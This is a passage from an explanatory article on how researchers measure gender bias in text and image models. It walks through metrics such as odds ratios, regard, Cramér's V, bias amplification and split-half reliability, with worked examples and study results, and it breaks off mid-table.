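where m is how often the word occurs in men's letters, M is the total number of words of that type (such as adjectives) in those letters, and f and F are the same counts for women. If "confident" makes up 30 of 1,000 adjectives in men's letters and 15 of 1,000 in women's, its odds ratio is (30/970)/(15/985), or about 2. In 120 short-prompt letters, agentic words as a group had an odds ratio of 1.18 and communal words one of 0.91, which are modest differences in a small sample.

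The larger experiment was a swap test in which ChatGPT and another model, Alpaca, wrote letters from male and female versions of the same biographies. Software then classified each sentence as agentic or communal. Men's letters had a significantly higher share of agentic sentences in both models. For ChatGPT, the t statistic (the difference in averages divided by its standard error) was 10.47. With about 6,000 letters, a value that high is very unlikely to arise by chance, but it does not show that the difference is large, because t grows with the number of letters. Wan and colleagues also examined claims that the biographies did not support. In women's letters, these invented passages were even less agentic than the letters as a whole.

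More recent results are less uniform. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reports that when a model wrote essays from biographies under neutral instructions, 61.0% of sentences about men and 59.1% of those about women were agentic. Under deliberately biased instructions, the share rose slightly to 63.1% for men but fell to 28.8% for women. An audit using only neutral prompts would have missed how easily the model produced the stereotype.

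### Why praise can still confine a woman to a caring role

Many audits use sentiment scores. A common version subtracts the number of negative sentences from the number of positive ones and divides by the total, giving a score from −1 to 1. Two invented references for engineers show what this score leaves out.

| | Reference for Anna | Reference for Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Anna is a joy to work with. She comforts anyone who is upset." | "Adam won our biggest contract. He redesigned the pump and now leads the team." |
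| Sentiment | 1 | 1 |
| Agentic sentences | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The references for Adam and Anna are both wholly positive, but only Adam's gives an employer a reason to hire an engineer. Anna's follows the prescriptive norm that women should be warm. A developer could even raise the average sentiment of women's references by adding more sentences like those in Anna's.

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, proposed a measure called regard, which describes how a sentence makes its subject look. Sentiment can miss this because it describes the tone of the whole sentence. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is negative in sentiment but positive in regard, while "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" is positive in sentiment but negative in regard. People's ratings of sentiment and regard had a correlation of 0.95 for sentences about how others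 saw a person, but only 0.70 for sentences about jobs, where neutral wording can describe work that people look down on.

Software now usually scores regard as the probability that a sentence is favourable to its subject minus the probability that it is unfavourable, averaged over the text. This helps detect contempt expressed in neutral language, but it doesn't flag the portrayal of Anna, because a reader would think well of her too. A stereotype can even raise the score. In Gadhia's stories from OLMo 3, teachers and nurses were among the occupations with the highest regard and mechanics had the lowest, so a model that wrote more women as teachers and nurses and fewer as mechanics would probably raise women's scores.

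To detect caring roles in a story, auditors need to measure its content. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) sorts the descriptive words in generated texts into warmth and competence, and finds that stories about women focus on warmth. *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), an opinion article, describes a similar pattern in the plots of stories from four chatbots. Across 112 prompts, the stories gave men plans and ambitions, and women emotions and caregiving. Auditors could count such plot elements by recording whether each character makes the decisions, has a job or looks after others.

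### Are the stories about women all alike?

A stereotype can also appear as sameness. If a model writes ten different lives for ten men and one life ten times for ten women, no single story need contain an objectionable word. Semantic diversity measures this. Software turns each story into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the auditor averages the distance between every pair of the N stories:

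semantic diversity = 2/(N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − cosine similarity of stories i and j), summed over all pairs i < j.

Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists of numbers for two stories point in the same direction, which means the software measures their content as alike. If the three pairs in a set of three stories have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their distances (1 minus similarity) are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the diversity is the average distance, 0.2.

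Technical settings can distort the diversity measure. By default, the software Gadhia used reads only the first 256 word pieces of a text, which would have cut off the end of 98.5% of the stories, so Gadhia doubled the limit. The measure also doesn't capture what the stories contain. Ten varied stories about women could all be about motherhood, and a model that made every man an engineer and every woman a nurse would show no gap if the stories about men were as similar to one another as the stories about women.

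### Links between gender and other traits

An auditor can ask a model to invent many people, then test whether their gender predicts their other attributes. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, call their version of this test the Persona Brainstorm Audit. They repeatedly asked 12 models from OpenAI and Mistral to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" until they had 10,000 profiles from each model. Every profile included a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest.

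They measured the link between two traits with Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1))),

where n is the number of profiles and k and r are the numbers of categories for the two traits. χ² adds up, over every combination of categories, the squared difference between the observed and expected counts divided by the expected count. The expected counts are those that would occur if the traits were unrelated.

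| Invented profiles | Engineers | Carers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 30 | 70 |
| 100 men | 70 | 30 |

If gender and occupation were unrelated, each cell would contain 50 people. Each cell differs from that by 20 and so adds 20²/50 = 8 to χ², which gives χ² = 32 and V = √(32/200) = 0.4. V runs from 0 for no link to 1 for a complete one. Because the same V is a stronger effect in a table with more categories, Cao and colleagues rescale it so that 1 marks the conventional threshold for a large effect. That threshold is V = 0.29 when the trait with fewer categories has four, so a rescaled score above 1 can still be far from a complete link.

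Across the 12 models, gender had a rescaled link of about 0.98 with occupation and 1.01 with interests, but only 0.42 with education and 0.48 with social class. Men clustered in technical and manual work and women in care and creative work, while non-binary people had the narrowest range of jobs. Newer models were not consistently better. The link between gender and occupation rose from 0.80 for GPT-4 to 0.94 for GPT-4o and 1.07 for GPT-5. Adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes produced no significant improvement on any of the 16 pairs of traits.

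V does not show the direction of an association. It would still be 0.4 if the table above had 70 women and 30 men as engineers, so an auditor has to look at the table itself to tell a stereotype from its reversal.

V also depends on how occupations are grouped. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to merge the models' job titles into broad categories, which people then checked. The healthcare category includes both nurses and doctors, so if a model made every nurse a woman and every doctor a man, in equal numbers, the category would look perfectly balanced. The original job titles remain available, but the headline scores do not reflect them.

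The prompt is also unusual because it includes a request for diversity and for 20 people in one answer. A model may therefore vary the later profiles to contrast with the earlier ones, and the results may not match what happens when a user asks for one character.

### Disparities that appear only in combination

A model can show no link between class and either gender or sexual orientation, yet treat some combinations of gender and orientation very differently. Suppose it generates equal numbers of heterosexual men, bisexual men, heterosexual women and bisexual women. All the heterosexual men and bisexual women are middle class, and all the bisexual men and heterosexual women are working class. Half of each gender and half of each orientation are then middle class, so V is 0 for both gender and orientation, although the two together determine everyone's class.

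Cao and colleagues found a milder version of this. GPT-5's rescaled links with social class were only 0.40 for gender and 0.42 for sexual orientation, yet it was one of six models that often made bisexual men lower class. Most models, by contrast, tended to make bisexual women middle class. The paper makes these comparisons from charts of percentages, without statistical tests, and some combinations may contain few people, so these patterns are less reliable than the scores for single traits.

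*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added traits to existing test items, for example changing "female employee" to "older female employee". Across ten models, the additions introduced some errors and removed others. A steady overall score therefore does not show that a model treats older and younger women alike.

### Errors in labelling and scoring

All these measures depend on software or people to label the outputs. Small errors matter most when one gender is rare. If p is the true share of women, s the share of women whom the software labels correctly and e the share of everyone else whom it mislabels as women, then

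measured share = p × s + (1 − p) × e.

With p = 2%, s = 95% and e = 2%, the measured share is 3.9%, almost double the true 2%. Finkley and colleagues checked their pronoun software against 200 stories they labelled by hand, and it scored 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken labels. That is a good score, but the software found only 513 female characters, few enough for an auditor to check them all by hand.

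Some texts contain no gendered pronouns to count. Among Gadhia's stories about people of a stated gender, 15.9% used the first person and had none. A language model that inferred gender from all the cues in the text matched the stated gender in 90.5% of the stories, chose the opposite gender in 5.5% and found no gender in the rest. Such a labeller may also use occupation as a cue. If it tends to label a nurse whose gender is unclear as a woman, it will add its own stereotype to the one it is supposed to measure.

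The same problem is worse for images, because a generated person has no pronoun or name, only an appearance. If an image model draws 50 female and 50 male surgeons, and a face classifier mistakes 15 women with short hair or surgical caps for men, the audit's result would be 35% women, which would wrongly attribute the classifier's error to the image model. Human raters can make the same mistake. An image audit such as *Beyond the Prompt* can therefore establish only how many of the people look like women to the rater or classifier labelling them.

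Word lists can misclassify sentences because they ignore context. A list that contains "lead" would count "she followed his lead" as agentic. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, tested several methods on sentences that people had verified as agentic or communal. Word lists were right 47% of the time and sentiment scores 52%, both close to chance. The classifier from the earlier study of reference letters reached 66%, which makes that study's findings less certain, and a new classifier reached 92%. But GPT-3.5 generated both the new classifier's training sentences and its test sentences, so its accuracy on other models' writing could be lower.

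These figures are a reason for caution when word counts show little gender difference. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no broad gender difference in the agentic and communal words of German résumés written by language models. The résumés may be balanced, or the word lists may have missed differences that a reader would notice.

Auditors increasingly use another language model to judge the outputs. The judge can classify "she followed his lead" as not agentic, but it may have gender biases or give higher scores to text that resembles its own. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to evaluate four models, two of which were also made by OpenAI. Agreement with a second judge is only limited evidence that the scores are reliable, as with the blame scores in GAMA-Bench.

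Hiding the gender before scoring is a simple precaution. Sheng and colleagues replaced the words for each group with "XYZ" so that their raters could not react to the group. An auditor can do the same with names, pronouns and words such as "mother", and compare the scores with those for the unmasked text. If a judge reads "XYZ comforts anyone who is upset" and rates XYZ as less competent than Adam in the same sentence, the difference comes from the judge.

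## What gender balance should outputs be compared with?

Accurate labels let an auditor measure the share of women in a set of stories or pictures, but judging that share requires a baseline. Studies of text and image models use or discuss four baselines: equal numbers of women and men, the gender balance of the present workforce or population, the balance in the training data, and a deliberate surplus of whichever gender is under-represented.

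Suppose women hold 30% of the jobs in an occupation, make up 20% of the people a model's training text mentions in that occupation, and make up 45% of the characters when users ask the model for stories about someone who works in it. A developer who wanted to over-represent women might aim for 60%, for example.

| Baseline | Women's share | The model's 45% compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 50% | 5 points below |
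| Present workforce | 30% | 15 points above |
| Training data | 20% | 25 points above |
| Deliberate over-representation | 60% | 15 points below |

An auditor could truthfully report any one of these rows. Whether the model has over-corrected also depends on the row. The model has over-corrected if the baseline is the workforce, because its 45% departs from the workforce's 30% in the direction opposite to the stereotype, but not if the baseline is an even split.

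### Equal numbers

An even split is the easiest baseline to use because it requires no statistics. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) note that earlier studies of image models typically assume an even split when they examine something other than occupations, such as facial expressions, because there are no labour statistics to use. There is also a moral case for an even split. Someone who asks for a picture of an engineer has not mentioned gender, and a model that draws women and men equally often gives nobody a reason to think the job belongs to the other sex.

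An even split is not always a simple baseline. If an auditor counts non-binary people as a third group, equal shares become a third each, far more than non-binary people's share of any population. For ethnicity, there is no obvious even split. According to In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?*, a magazine article on gender bias in generated content, some systems appear to spread their outputs evenly over a few broad racial groups, which may match no real population.

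A model can also score well on parity while underrepresenting women in jobs they mostly do. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of the image model Stable Diffusion, the newest of them from 2024. In the ten occupations they class as historically female, such as librarian and receptionist, 45% of the people generated by the newest version were men. That is close to an even split, but women hold about 81% of those jobs on average. In the ten historically male occupations, about 95% of the people generated by the same version were men.

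The choice of baseline also changes which version looks best:

| Stable Diffusion version | Average distance from an even split (points) | Average gap from women's share of the workforce (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 28.9 | −27.1 |
| 2.1 | 31.5 | −27.6 |
| XL | 32.5 | −31.2 |
| 3 Medium | 29.1 | −20.4 |

Measured against an even split, version 3 Medium is no better than version 1.5. Measured against the workforce, it is the best of the four. The two columns can disagree because a version that drew 90% of receptionists as women rather than 60% would move towards the workforce and away from an even split. (The abstract puts the gap from the workforce at 20 to 46 points "on average", but the 46 applies only to the historically female occupations.)

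Software identified which people in these images looked like women. One of the researchers checked only 50 of the images and agreed with the software on 48. An error rate that low could not account for gaps of 20 points or more. But these are older models, and text models often err in the other direction, overrepresenting women relative to the workforce.

### The present workforce

One advantage of comparing outputs with the workforce is that anyone can check the figures. The comparison also requires only that a model's outputs not mislead people about who does which job.

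The auditor still has to decide which figures to use. Gupta and Brown give women's share of surgeons as 22% in 2023, while Menz and colleagues used 18% for 2022. Broad job titles are a bigger problem because they combine fields with different gender balances. Women are 48% of American scientists, and the four versions of Stable Diffusion drew between 1% and 18% of scientists as women. But "scientist" includes both physicists, who are about 20% women, and psychologists, who are about 75% women. If the models draw people in physics laboratories when prompted for a "scientist", the highest result, 18%, is close to women's actual share of that field.

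For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown averaged two official categories, janitors (29% women) and housekeeping cleaners (89%), to get 46%. The models drew 8 to 20% women, which is 9 to 81 points too low, depending on the model and category. Women are underrepresented whichever category is used, but for chief executives the benchmark can change the direction of the gap. Women are 31% of chief executives in US labour statistics but only about 10% at the 500 largest companies, so a model that drew 20% women would show too few compared with the national figure and too many compared with the large companies. All these figures are American, so they are a poor guide for a user in Lagos or Oslo.

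A deeper objection to using workforce figures as the baseline is that gender norms may have produced them. If boys avoid nursing because they expect their friends to laugh, a model that depicts 88% of nurses as women matches the American workforce but also repeats the norm. Such a model passes an audit with this baseline by design, much as a classifier that perfectly reproduces biased labels satisfies equalized odds.

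### Deliberate over-representation

A developer might have a model show a higher share of women among surgeons than hospitals employ because pictures can affect what people expect, though the evidence for this is still thin. In-Mind cites research from 2025 suggesting that pictures that go against stereotypes may weaken users' stereotypes, but adds that researchers know much more about what models produce than about how those outputs affect people.

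Nothing determines whether this baseline should set the share of female surgeons at 55% or 90%. Its defenders usually describe it as temporary, which leaves open who decides when to stop. It is also easy to confuse with adding women in every occupation, but over-representing the under-represented gender would mean more women among mechanics and more men among nurses. In-Mind suggests that attempts to counter bias can produce lopsided results like those of the older GPT models that Fulgu and Capraro tested, which assigned masculine phrases to girls more readily than feminine phrases to boys.

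The best-known failure of such a policy involved ethnicity as much as gender. In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's image generator after it produced female popes, Black Vikings and soldiers from ethnic minorities in German Second World War uniforms. Richter and colleagues point out that the soldiers were offensive as well as inaccurate, because the Nazi regime murdered members of the minorities shown in its uniforms.

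A picture of the German army in the 1940s can be factually wrong, but a prompt for "a CEO" has no factual answer because it describes no particular person. The Gemini episode is therefore strong evidence against applying one diversity rule to every prompt, but weak evidence about how often a model should draw a woman when someone asks for a surgeon.

### What do users prefer?

One way to choose between these baselines is to ask the people who use the models. Richter and colleagues surveyed 719 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first estimated how many out of ten people in various groups were men or women, and answered other questions that disguised the study's purpose. Each then saw 11 generated images of ten people from one of six categories: CEO, firefighter, nurse, kindergarten teacher ("kindergartner" in the study), thief or terrorist. The images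 ranged from no women to ten, and participants chose the balance they found appropriate.

On average, the participants' choices were close to what they believed was the real balance. For firefighters, kindergarten teachers and thieves, their choices and beliefs did not differ significantly. For CEOs, nurses and terrorists, they preferred a somewhat more even balance than they believed was real. Women and men answered similarly, and so did people with more and less sexist attitudes.

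Participants matched their own estimate of the real balance exactly in 26% of responses. In only 5%, they chose an even split although they thought the real balance was uneven. In another 12%, they put the smaller group in the majority. In a further 14%, they wanted to see only the majority gender, perhaps because they wanted a typical example rather than a realistic group. Most of the remaining responses were close to the participant's estimate. Richter and colleagues suggest that some of these participants were trying to match their estimate but had forgotten it after so many questions, so the share of responses meant to match is probably higher than 26%.

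The title's summary, that users prefer real proportions, is least accurate for CEOs. Only 18% of participants chose the share of women they believed was real, while 64% chose a higher share. Most of that 64% still chose a male majority, so the share they preferred was between their estimate and parity.

The study is good evidence that few Americans expect parity from an image generator, but it cannot establish which balance is fair. Participants preferred a balance that matched their beliefs about the real one, but those beliefs may be wrong, and pictures help form them. If stereotyped images lead people to overestimate how many firefighters are men, a developer who follows their preferences will produce more such images.

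Preferences can also express the norm that an audit is meant to detect. In-Mind describes a test of software that recommended university subjects. Users rated suggestions that went against gender stereotypes significantly worse and preferred the biased version. Their ratings do not make it fair to steer women away from engineering. Richter and colleagues themselves hold that preferences do not automatically determine what is ethically appropriate. They accept that developers may depart from what users expect if they openly state the values behind that choice. A survey cannot settle whether an ideal such as parity is the right target in an unjust society, which is a question for political philosophy.

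### Training data and bias amplification

Comparing outputs with the training data answers a narrower question, which is whether the model has made an imbalance worse. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced a metric for this a year before they published WinoBias. They studied software that labels photographs with an activity and the gender of the person doing it. For each activity they computed

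women's share = photographs labelled with the activity and a woman / photographs labelled with the activity and either gender.

Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training photographs and 84% in the model's labels for new photographs. Bias amplification is the difference between the two, here 18 percentage points. It averaged 5 points across all activities, each measured for its majority gender.

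A later version of the metric compares distances from an even split:

amplification = |women's share of outputs − 50| − |women's share of training data − 50|.

For the invented occupation this gives |45 − 50| − |20 − 50| = −25, so the model reduced the imbalance by 25 points. The formula is unreliable if the majority changes. If the model had made 80% of the characters women, amplification would be |80 − 50| − |20 − 50| = 0, as if nothing had changed. Studies that use the formula therefore need to exclude such occupations or report them separately.

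Comparing outputs with the training data separates what the model adds from what the data already contained, which helps a developer decide what to fix. Outside auditors can seldom make this comparison, because most companies do not release their training data. It also treats the data as the standard. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) notes that a perfectly accurate model always has zero amplification, which makes the metric bias-preserving. The paper illustrates the danger with COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. Its amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold, yet its false positive rates differed widely between two racial groups.

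### Which way does the bias run?

The 2017 metric combines two different faults. A model may be too ready to label a woman as cooking, or too ready to label someone who is cooking as a woman. Wang and Russakovsky separate them. With A for gender and a hat for the model's label, as before, let T = 1 if the task or trait is present. For each gender a they compute

- from gender to task: P(T̂ = 1 | A = a) − P(T = 1 | A = a);
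- from task to gender: P(Â = a | T = 1) − P(A = a | T = 1).

An increase counts as amplification if the gender and the task are positively correlated in the data, and a decrease does if they are negatively correlated. The score is the average over all combinations of gender and task.

In a set of 80 photographs based on their example, 30 of the 40 women and 10 of the 40 men are painting. One model recognises everyone's gender but labels 36 of the women and 6 of the men as painting. Another recognises painting perfectly but mistakes 4 of the 10 men who are painting for women.

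| | Model that mislabels the task | Model that mislabels gender |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of those labelled as painting (75% in the data) | 36/42 = 86% | 34/40 = 85% |
| Amplification by the 2017 metric | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| From gender to task | (0.15 + 0.10)/2 = 0.125 | 0 |
| From task to gender | 0 | (0.10 + 0.10)/2 = 0.10 |

For the first model, the share of women labelled as painting rises by 0.15, from 30/40 to 36/40, and the share of men falls by 0.10, from 10/40 to 6/40. The 2017 metric hardly distinguishes the two models, although fixing one would require a better detector of painting and fixing the other would require a better detector of gender, or no gender detector at all. Wang and Russakovsky argue that software rarely has a good reason to predict gender.

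They found the same confusion in the original results. Zhao and colleagues had reported that men's share of people with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. But the model detected keyboards too rarely in photographs of men, and the share rose because it labelled too many people with keyboards as men. Across all objects, adjusting the threshold for predicting "man" so that the model did so at the right overall rate cut amplification from 0.040 to 0.001.

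When a user asks for a story or picture about someone in a particular job, the main problem is that the model may infer the person's gender from the job. In résumé scoring, the model may instead infer a person's fit for the job from their gender.

The directional metric can miss a model's gender bias when the training data are balanced. Suppose women make up half of the people in the photographs and half of the people painting, but the model labels 90% of the painters as women. The data contain no link between gender and painting for the metric to compare with, so it treats the rise of 0.4 for women and the fall of 0.4 for men alike, and they cancel to zero. *DPA* (2024) observes that no earlier metric could measure both increases and decreases in each direction when the data are balanced, and proposes one that can.

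When a model completes a sentence, no photograph fixes the right answer, so the auditor has to choose a baseline even to calculate amplification. Wang and Russakovsky had FitBERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, choose pronouns for people in various occupations. They then scored the same outputs against four baselines:

| Baseline | Amplification from occupation to pronoun |
|---|---|
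| Equal shares of "he" and "she" | 0.137 |
| Equal shares of "he", "she" and "they" | 0.091 |
| English Wikipedia, part of the model's training data | 0.037 |
| US workforce, 2016 | −0.125 |

FitBERT favoured "he" in general, which made some occupations more stereotyped and others less so. These two effects roughly cancelled in the average. Wang and Russakovsky therefore warn against concluding that the model weakened the stereotypes, even though it seems to have done so when compared with the workforce.

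### When prompts and captions differ

Even an auditor who has the training data can compare the wrong things. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) used an early version of Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of people in 62 occupations, then compared them with the captioned photographs the model was trained on. Women were 25% of the engineers in the photographs but 10% of those in the generated pictures. Amplification averaged 12.6 percentage points across occupations and prompts.

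Much of it came from how people write captions. They tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, as in "young female mechanic". Captions stated the person's gender for 68% of the photographs of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. The prompts in such audits never state gender, so the fair comparison is with captions that don't either.

Suppose the training data contain 100 photographs of mechanics, 20 of women and 80 of men, and the captions for 6 of the women and 56 of the men do not mention gender. Women are 20% of all the mechanics but only about 10% of those whose captions say just "mechanic". A model that exactly reproduced the gender balance of the photographs with those captions would draw about 10% women, and an auditor who compared this with 20% would wrongly conclude that the model had halved women's share. The real figures for engineers follow this pattern. Women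 were 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned gender, 10% of those whose captions did not, and 10% of those in the generated pictures.

Captions and prompts differ in other ways too. A caption with the word "president" may refer to the head of a basketball team, whereas the model takes a short prompt for a president to mean a head of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the captions most similar to their prompts, and finally used the captions themselves as prompts:

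| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many of those captions state the person's gender, which the model follows. Amplification was 2.05 points for captions that don't. It is still fair to conclude that most of the original 12.6 points came from the choice of comparison. This doesn't help a user who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten, but it does change the remedy. A developer could rewrite the captions to resemble what users type, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest, instead of looking for a fault in how the model learns.

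Some amplification does arise inside image models. At each step in making a picture, a technique called guidance compares what the model would draw for the prompt with what it would draw for an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) finds that this tends to increase the share of whichever gender is the real-world majority in an occupation. In Stable Diffusion 3, the average increase was 8.4 points for mostly male occupations and 5.2 for mostly female ones. The paper attributes this gap to the model drawing too many women for the empty prompt, so that exaggerating the difference from those pictures pushes the result towards men. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards men, the gap nearly disappeared in Stable Diffusion 3 and shrank in another model.

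### From a text corpus to a language model

Few language models allow this kind of tracing, but the OLMo family does because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced 220 occupations from Dolma, the text corpus behind the first OLMo, to the stories and descriptions the model produced. For each occupation, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that named it. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%.

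They then collected over three million responses from the base model, which had only initial training on text, and from two versions with post-training. The base model followed the corpus closely but made most occupations even more male. The first post-trained version was more balanced, and the second over-represented women in most occupations. Yet traditionally male occupations gained the fewest women.

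Thaler and colleagues also measured how far each share was from an even split. A distance of 0.25, for example, means 75% of one gender and 25% of the other.

| | Dolma corpus | Base model | First post-trained version | Second post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
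| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

On average, the second post-trained version is exactly as far from parity as the corpus, but the corpus leans towards men and that version leans mostly towards women. In healthcare support, where the base model was almost balanced, post-training created a large gender gap.

Counting words in the same sentence is a rough method. "The nurse handed him a form" counts as a male mention of a nurse, although "him" probably refers to a patient. The strong correlation between the corpus and the base model suggests that such errors did not hide the pattern.

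Gadhia repeated the exercise in 2026 on a newer model, OLMo 3, testing the base model and the version produced by each stage of post-training. The stages were supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), preference training (on pairs of better and worse answers), and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Each of the four checkpoints wrote stories about people in 15 occupations, 19,200 stories in all. The prompts stated the person's gender for half the stories and let the model choose it for the rest.

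| Checkpoint | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

Odds are the probability of a female character divided by that of a male one. If the base model made half the characters in an occupation women, the odds were 1, and multiplying them by 3.14 gives 76% women. If it made 2% of them women, the same multiplication gives only 6%, so a model can write more women overall and still keep its stereotypes. The odds of a female character were about eight times as high for secretaries as for artists, and for carpenters they were less than a hundredth of those for artists. The final model wrote a larger share of women than the US workforce contains in all but the most male-dominated occupations, including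 some that women already dominate and where they are therefore not the under-represented gender. Post-training also increased variety more in stories about men than in stories about women, but only when the prompt stated the person's gender.

The increase from 1 to 2.31 after fine-tuning may come partly from a change of prompt. The base model cannot follow instructions, so Gadhia gave it the opening of a story to continue, but told the later checkpoints to write a story. The study by Thaler and colleagues has the same problem. The three later checkpoints received the same prompts, but the differences between them are small and their confidence intervals overlap widely.

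Gadhia looked for a cause in the fine-tuning data, about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and answers. Female words such as "she" and "mother" outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, far too little to explain odds that more than doubled. Where the 15 occupations appeared in the data, most of the workers were men, which should have made the model write about men more often. The preference data may partly explain the result. In the data for the first OLMo, Thaler and colleagues found that male words dominated the preferred answers less than the rejected ones, which might have taught the model to write about women more often. Gadhia's count covers only the supervised fine-tuning data, so it does not test this idea for OLMo 3.

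The base models also differed. The first OLMo wrote too few women in most occupations compared with the workforce, while the base version of OLMo 3 wrote too many in nearly all of the 84 that Gadhia considered for the study. Post-training therefore cannot be the only reason recent models write so many women. The prompts may also matter, because those for OLMo 3 explicitly invited the model to fill in missing details such as gender.

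These gaps in the explanation matter to a developer who has already chosen a baseline. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider an image model meant to draw women in each profession as often as they appear in US labour statistics. Giving women that share of the training data is not enough, and no known training method reliably produces the desired result, so companies have tended to adjust the outputs instead. When OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men as CEOs, the company secretly added words such as "female" to users' prompts. Biderman and colleagues point out that this made the pictures more varied but left the model's underlying associations unchanged.

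## Do different audits agree, and can regulation rely on their scores?

Two auditors who agree on a baseline can still get different results because they use different audit instruments, which are fixed sets of prompts or cases with a rule for scoring the outputs. In Bolzoni and Capraro's studies, for example, a model's tilt toward one gender when guessing who wrote a child's phrase did not predict how it judged violence against women and men. If instruments often give conflicting results like this, an employer who asks which model is least biased will get an answer that depends on the instrument.

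Early work on this problem examined measures taken inside a model, such as associations between word embeddings. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 comparison by Delobelle and colleagues, which found that these measures correlated poorly with one another and with the models' behaviour. Outside auditors of commercial models usually see only the outputs, so Guey and colleagues tested whether instruments that score outputs agree any better.

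### Detection, direction and ranking

To detect bias, an auditor only needs to show that scores differ from the baseline by more than chance would explain. To establish the direction of the bias, the auditor must also show that the sign stays the same when the test items are replaced with similar ones. Ranking models is harder because it depends on the differences between them, which may be much smaller than the bias they share. If ten models all score between 0.50 and 0.60 and each score could be off by 0.10, all ten are clearly biased, but nobody can tell which is most biased.

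A ranking of models is of little use unless the audit is reliable, meaning that a new sample of test items would give much the same result. Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the items into two halves, scoring every model on each half and correlating the two sets of scores. Four invented models illustrate the method.

| Model | Score on one half of the items | Score on the other half |
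|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The correlation r between the two halves of the instrument is 0.6. Half an instrument is noisier than the whole, so researchers adjust this correlation with the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which here gives a split-half reliability of 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. A reliability near 0 would mean that the models' ranking is mostly due to chance.

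Reliable instruments can still disagree with one another if they measure different things. Kendall's W measures the agreement among m instruments that each rank n models:

W = 12S/(m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total. Suppose three instruments rank the four models.

| Model | Ranks from the three instruments | Total | Squared difference from 7.5 |
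|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4 | 7 | 0.25 |
| B | 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 2.25 |
| C | 3, 4, 2 | 9 | 2.25 |
| D | 4, 3, 1 | 8 | 0.25 |

S is 5, so W = 60/(9 × 60) = 0.11. Three identical rankings would give a W of 1. Random rankings average 1/m, or 0.33 for three instruments, because some agreement arises by chance. A W of 0.11 is therefore no sign of agreement.

### Ten instruments and ten frontier models

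Guey and colleagues rebuilt ten instruments from published designs or their own and ran them on ten models. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large and five Chinese models, including DeepSeek V3.2. Each instrument had 12 to 40 items about gender and occupations, 268 in all, and every model answered every item three times.

The researchers converted the results to a common scale, on which a positive score means the result favours men or matches the stereotype and a negative score means it favours women. Eight instruments gave usable directional scores.

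| Instrument | What the model does | Average size of bias | Average signed score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes an invented person | 0.57 | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| Hiring | Chooses between equal candidates, with no neutral option | 0.39 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | +0.27 | 0.57 |
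| OpinionQA | Answers a survey on opinions about work | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Reference Letters | Writes letters, scored by agentic and communal words | 0.14 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| BOLD | Continues a text, scored by sentiment | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about people | 0.04 | 0.00 | −1.89 |

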